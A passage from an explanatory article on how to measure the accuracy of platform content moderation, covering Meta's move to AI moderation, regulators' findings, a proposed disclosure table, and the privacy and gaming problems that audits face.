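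Staff have described the change very differently. They told The Guardian that the software misses nuance, especially outside English. One of them said some moderation teams had lost as much as two-thirds of their staff, according to Aisha Down's article, quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. An insider quoted by the Financial Times said the models still removed harmless posts or quietly made them less visible, and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight.

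These accounts come from a few employees, so they don't show how often the software errs across billions of posts. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs may also notice its failures more than its successes. Meta has an interest too, because the change should save it billions a year, according to the Financial Times. Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the change.

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, while the AI makes 80 in major languages, which account for 90% of decisions, and 150 in the rest. The AI's average is 87, which is 13% fewer than the humans', even though it makes 50% more mistakes than they do in the smaller languages. Publishing results by language and type of harm would test the employees' criticism directly. Meta's announcement that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online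 doesn't test it, because it concerns coverage rather than accuracy.

Outside counts of wrongful bans can't settle the dispute either. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. The monthly rate rose about sixfold. This could mean that Meta banned more people, or that more banned people had heard of the group. The count is a good reason to audit account bans, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

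### What regulators have found

Regulators can demand information that researchers can't get, but so far they have mostly examined whether people can file a complaint and how quickly platforms respond. Both are easier to check than whether the platforms' decisions were right.

For example, the European Commission's inquiry into Meta, which led to the binding commitments described earlier, identified a barrier to complaints but didn't estimate how many of the complaints that got through were wrongly denied.

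In a survey published in 2022 by Ofcom, the UK regulator, two-thirds of people aged 13 to 24 had recently encountered potentially harmful content online, but only about one in six had reported it. Some of the others saw no need to act, while some didn't know what to do or thought it would make no difference. The gap suggests that even a perfect audit of filed complaints would leave out many people with a valid complaint. It isn't a miss rate, though, because the survey covers content that users considered potentially harmful, and much of that may have broken no rule.

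Australia's eSafety Commissioner can legally compel companies to answer questions about safety. In December 2022 it reported that companies' average response times to user reports of child sexual exploitation ranged from four minutes at Snap to two days at Microsoft, or 19 days if a report needed a second review. In January 2024 it reported that X had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts, and 75% slower for hateful direct messages, since Elon Musk bought the company.

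The companies supplied these figures themselves, and an average response time doesn't show how often a platform makes either kind of error. If a platform starts closing difficult complaints unread, its response time improves. Regulators could use the same powers to demand a random sample of denied complaints and have experts judge them.

### The minimum a platform should disclose

In its wish list for reports on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Techdirt also asks platforms to state how many individuals the requests concerned, which companies filed requests for other people, and how they count a request that falls under several laws, as one about a minor's nude selfie might. These details would expose duplicate counting and mass filing. The list also includes the share of requests a platform rejects, but that isn't an error rate. If a platform rejects 5% of requests, every rejection might be a mistake,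 and many of the requests it grants might be invalid.

A useful minimum would combine those counts with an audit, and would cover each major harm, action and language separately.

| What to disclose | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Complaints people started, filed, had granted and had denied, with unread ones listed separately | Where valid complaints can disappear |
| Errors in random samples of denials and grants, with sample sizes and margins of error | The miss rate and false-alarm rate |
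| The standard the auditors applied, and how often they disagreed | Whether the error rates are reliable |
| The share of decisions that software made alone | Whether errors differ between software and people |
| The median time to a decision, and the time within which 90% of complaints get one | Long waits that an average hides |
| Appeals by reporters and by posters, with results for each | Which side has trouble getting mistakes corrected |

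This would take relatively little expert time. At half an hour per case, experts would need 400 hours to make the 800 judgements in the worked example, for 130,000 complaints. Separate samples for ten harms or languages would take about 4,000 hours, which a large platform could staff but a small forum probably couldn't. A small platform could publish the counts and have an outside body check a few dozen cases.

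Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. A Techdirt article predicts that platforms will publish their average removal time only if it is under the 48-hour legal limit. Platforms would probably treat miss rates the same way, so readers would see figures mainly from those that did well. EU law offers a partial solution. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, though platforms can object on grounds such as trade secrets. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, which is much less sensitive than complaint files.

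### Privacy and gaming

Privacy is a serious objection to auditing the complaints that most need it. Someone who reports an intimate image wants fewer people to see it, but an audit shows it to more strangers. The platform may also have to keep a copy of an image it has just removed. The law bars ordinary outside experts from auditing child abuse material, so an authorised body would have to do it.

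Sampling limits the intrusion to a few hundred cases. Experts can work on the platform's own secure computers, with no way to copy files, and can judge many complaints from a blurred image and the surrounding messages. The platform could also let people who file complaints opt out. If those with the most distressing cases opt out more often, the results will be biased, so auditors should report how many people opted out. Auditors can also submit test reports about fictional people, as in the X experiment, so that no one has to see a real victim's image.

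Published figures can identify people too. Automattic received only one notice in each of three categories, so an error rate for any of them would reveal the outcome of a single person's complaint. Platforms can combine such small categories before publishing and give the detailed figures only to the regulator.

Companies also object that disclosure helps attackers. This is a good argument for keeping exact thresholds and detection signals secret, since a scammer could use them to stay just below the limit. It is weaker for error rates, because a scammer can't use them to work out how to word a message. A high miss rate for one language could still attract abusers who use that language. A platform could give that figure to the regulator immediately and publish it a few months later, after it has had time to fix the problem.

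Platforms can also game an audit. If a company knows which complaints the auditor will check, it can handle those more carefully, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the decisions are final. A company could also reduce its miss rate by discouraging valid complaints. In the worked example, if a longer form drove away half of the 15,000 people whose valid complaints the platform would have denied, the miss rate would fall from 36% to 22%, even though the platform helped no additional people. Publishing how many people start a complaint and how many finish it would make this much easier to spot.
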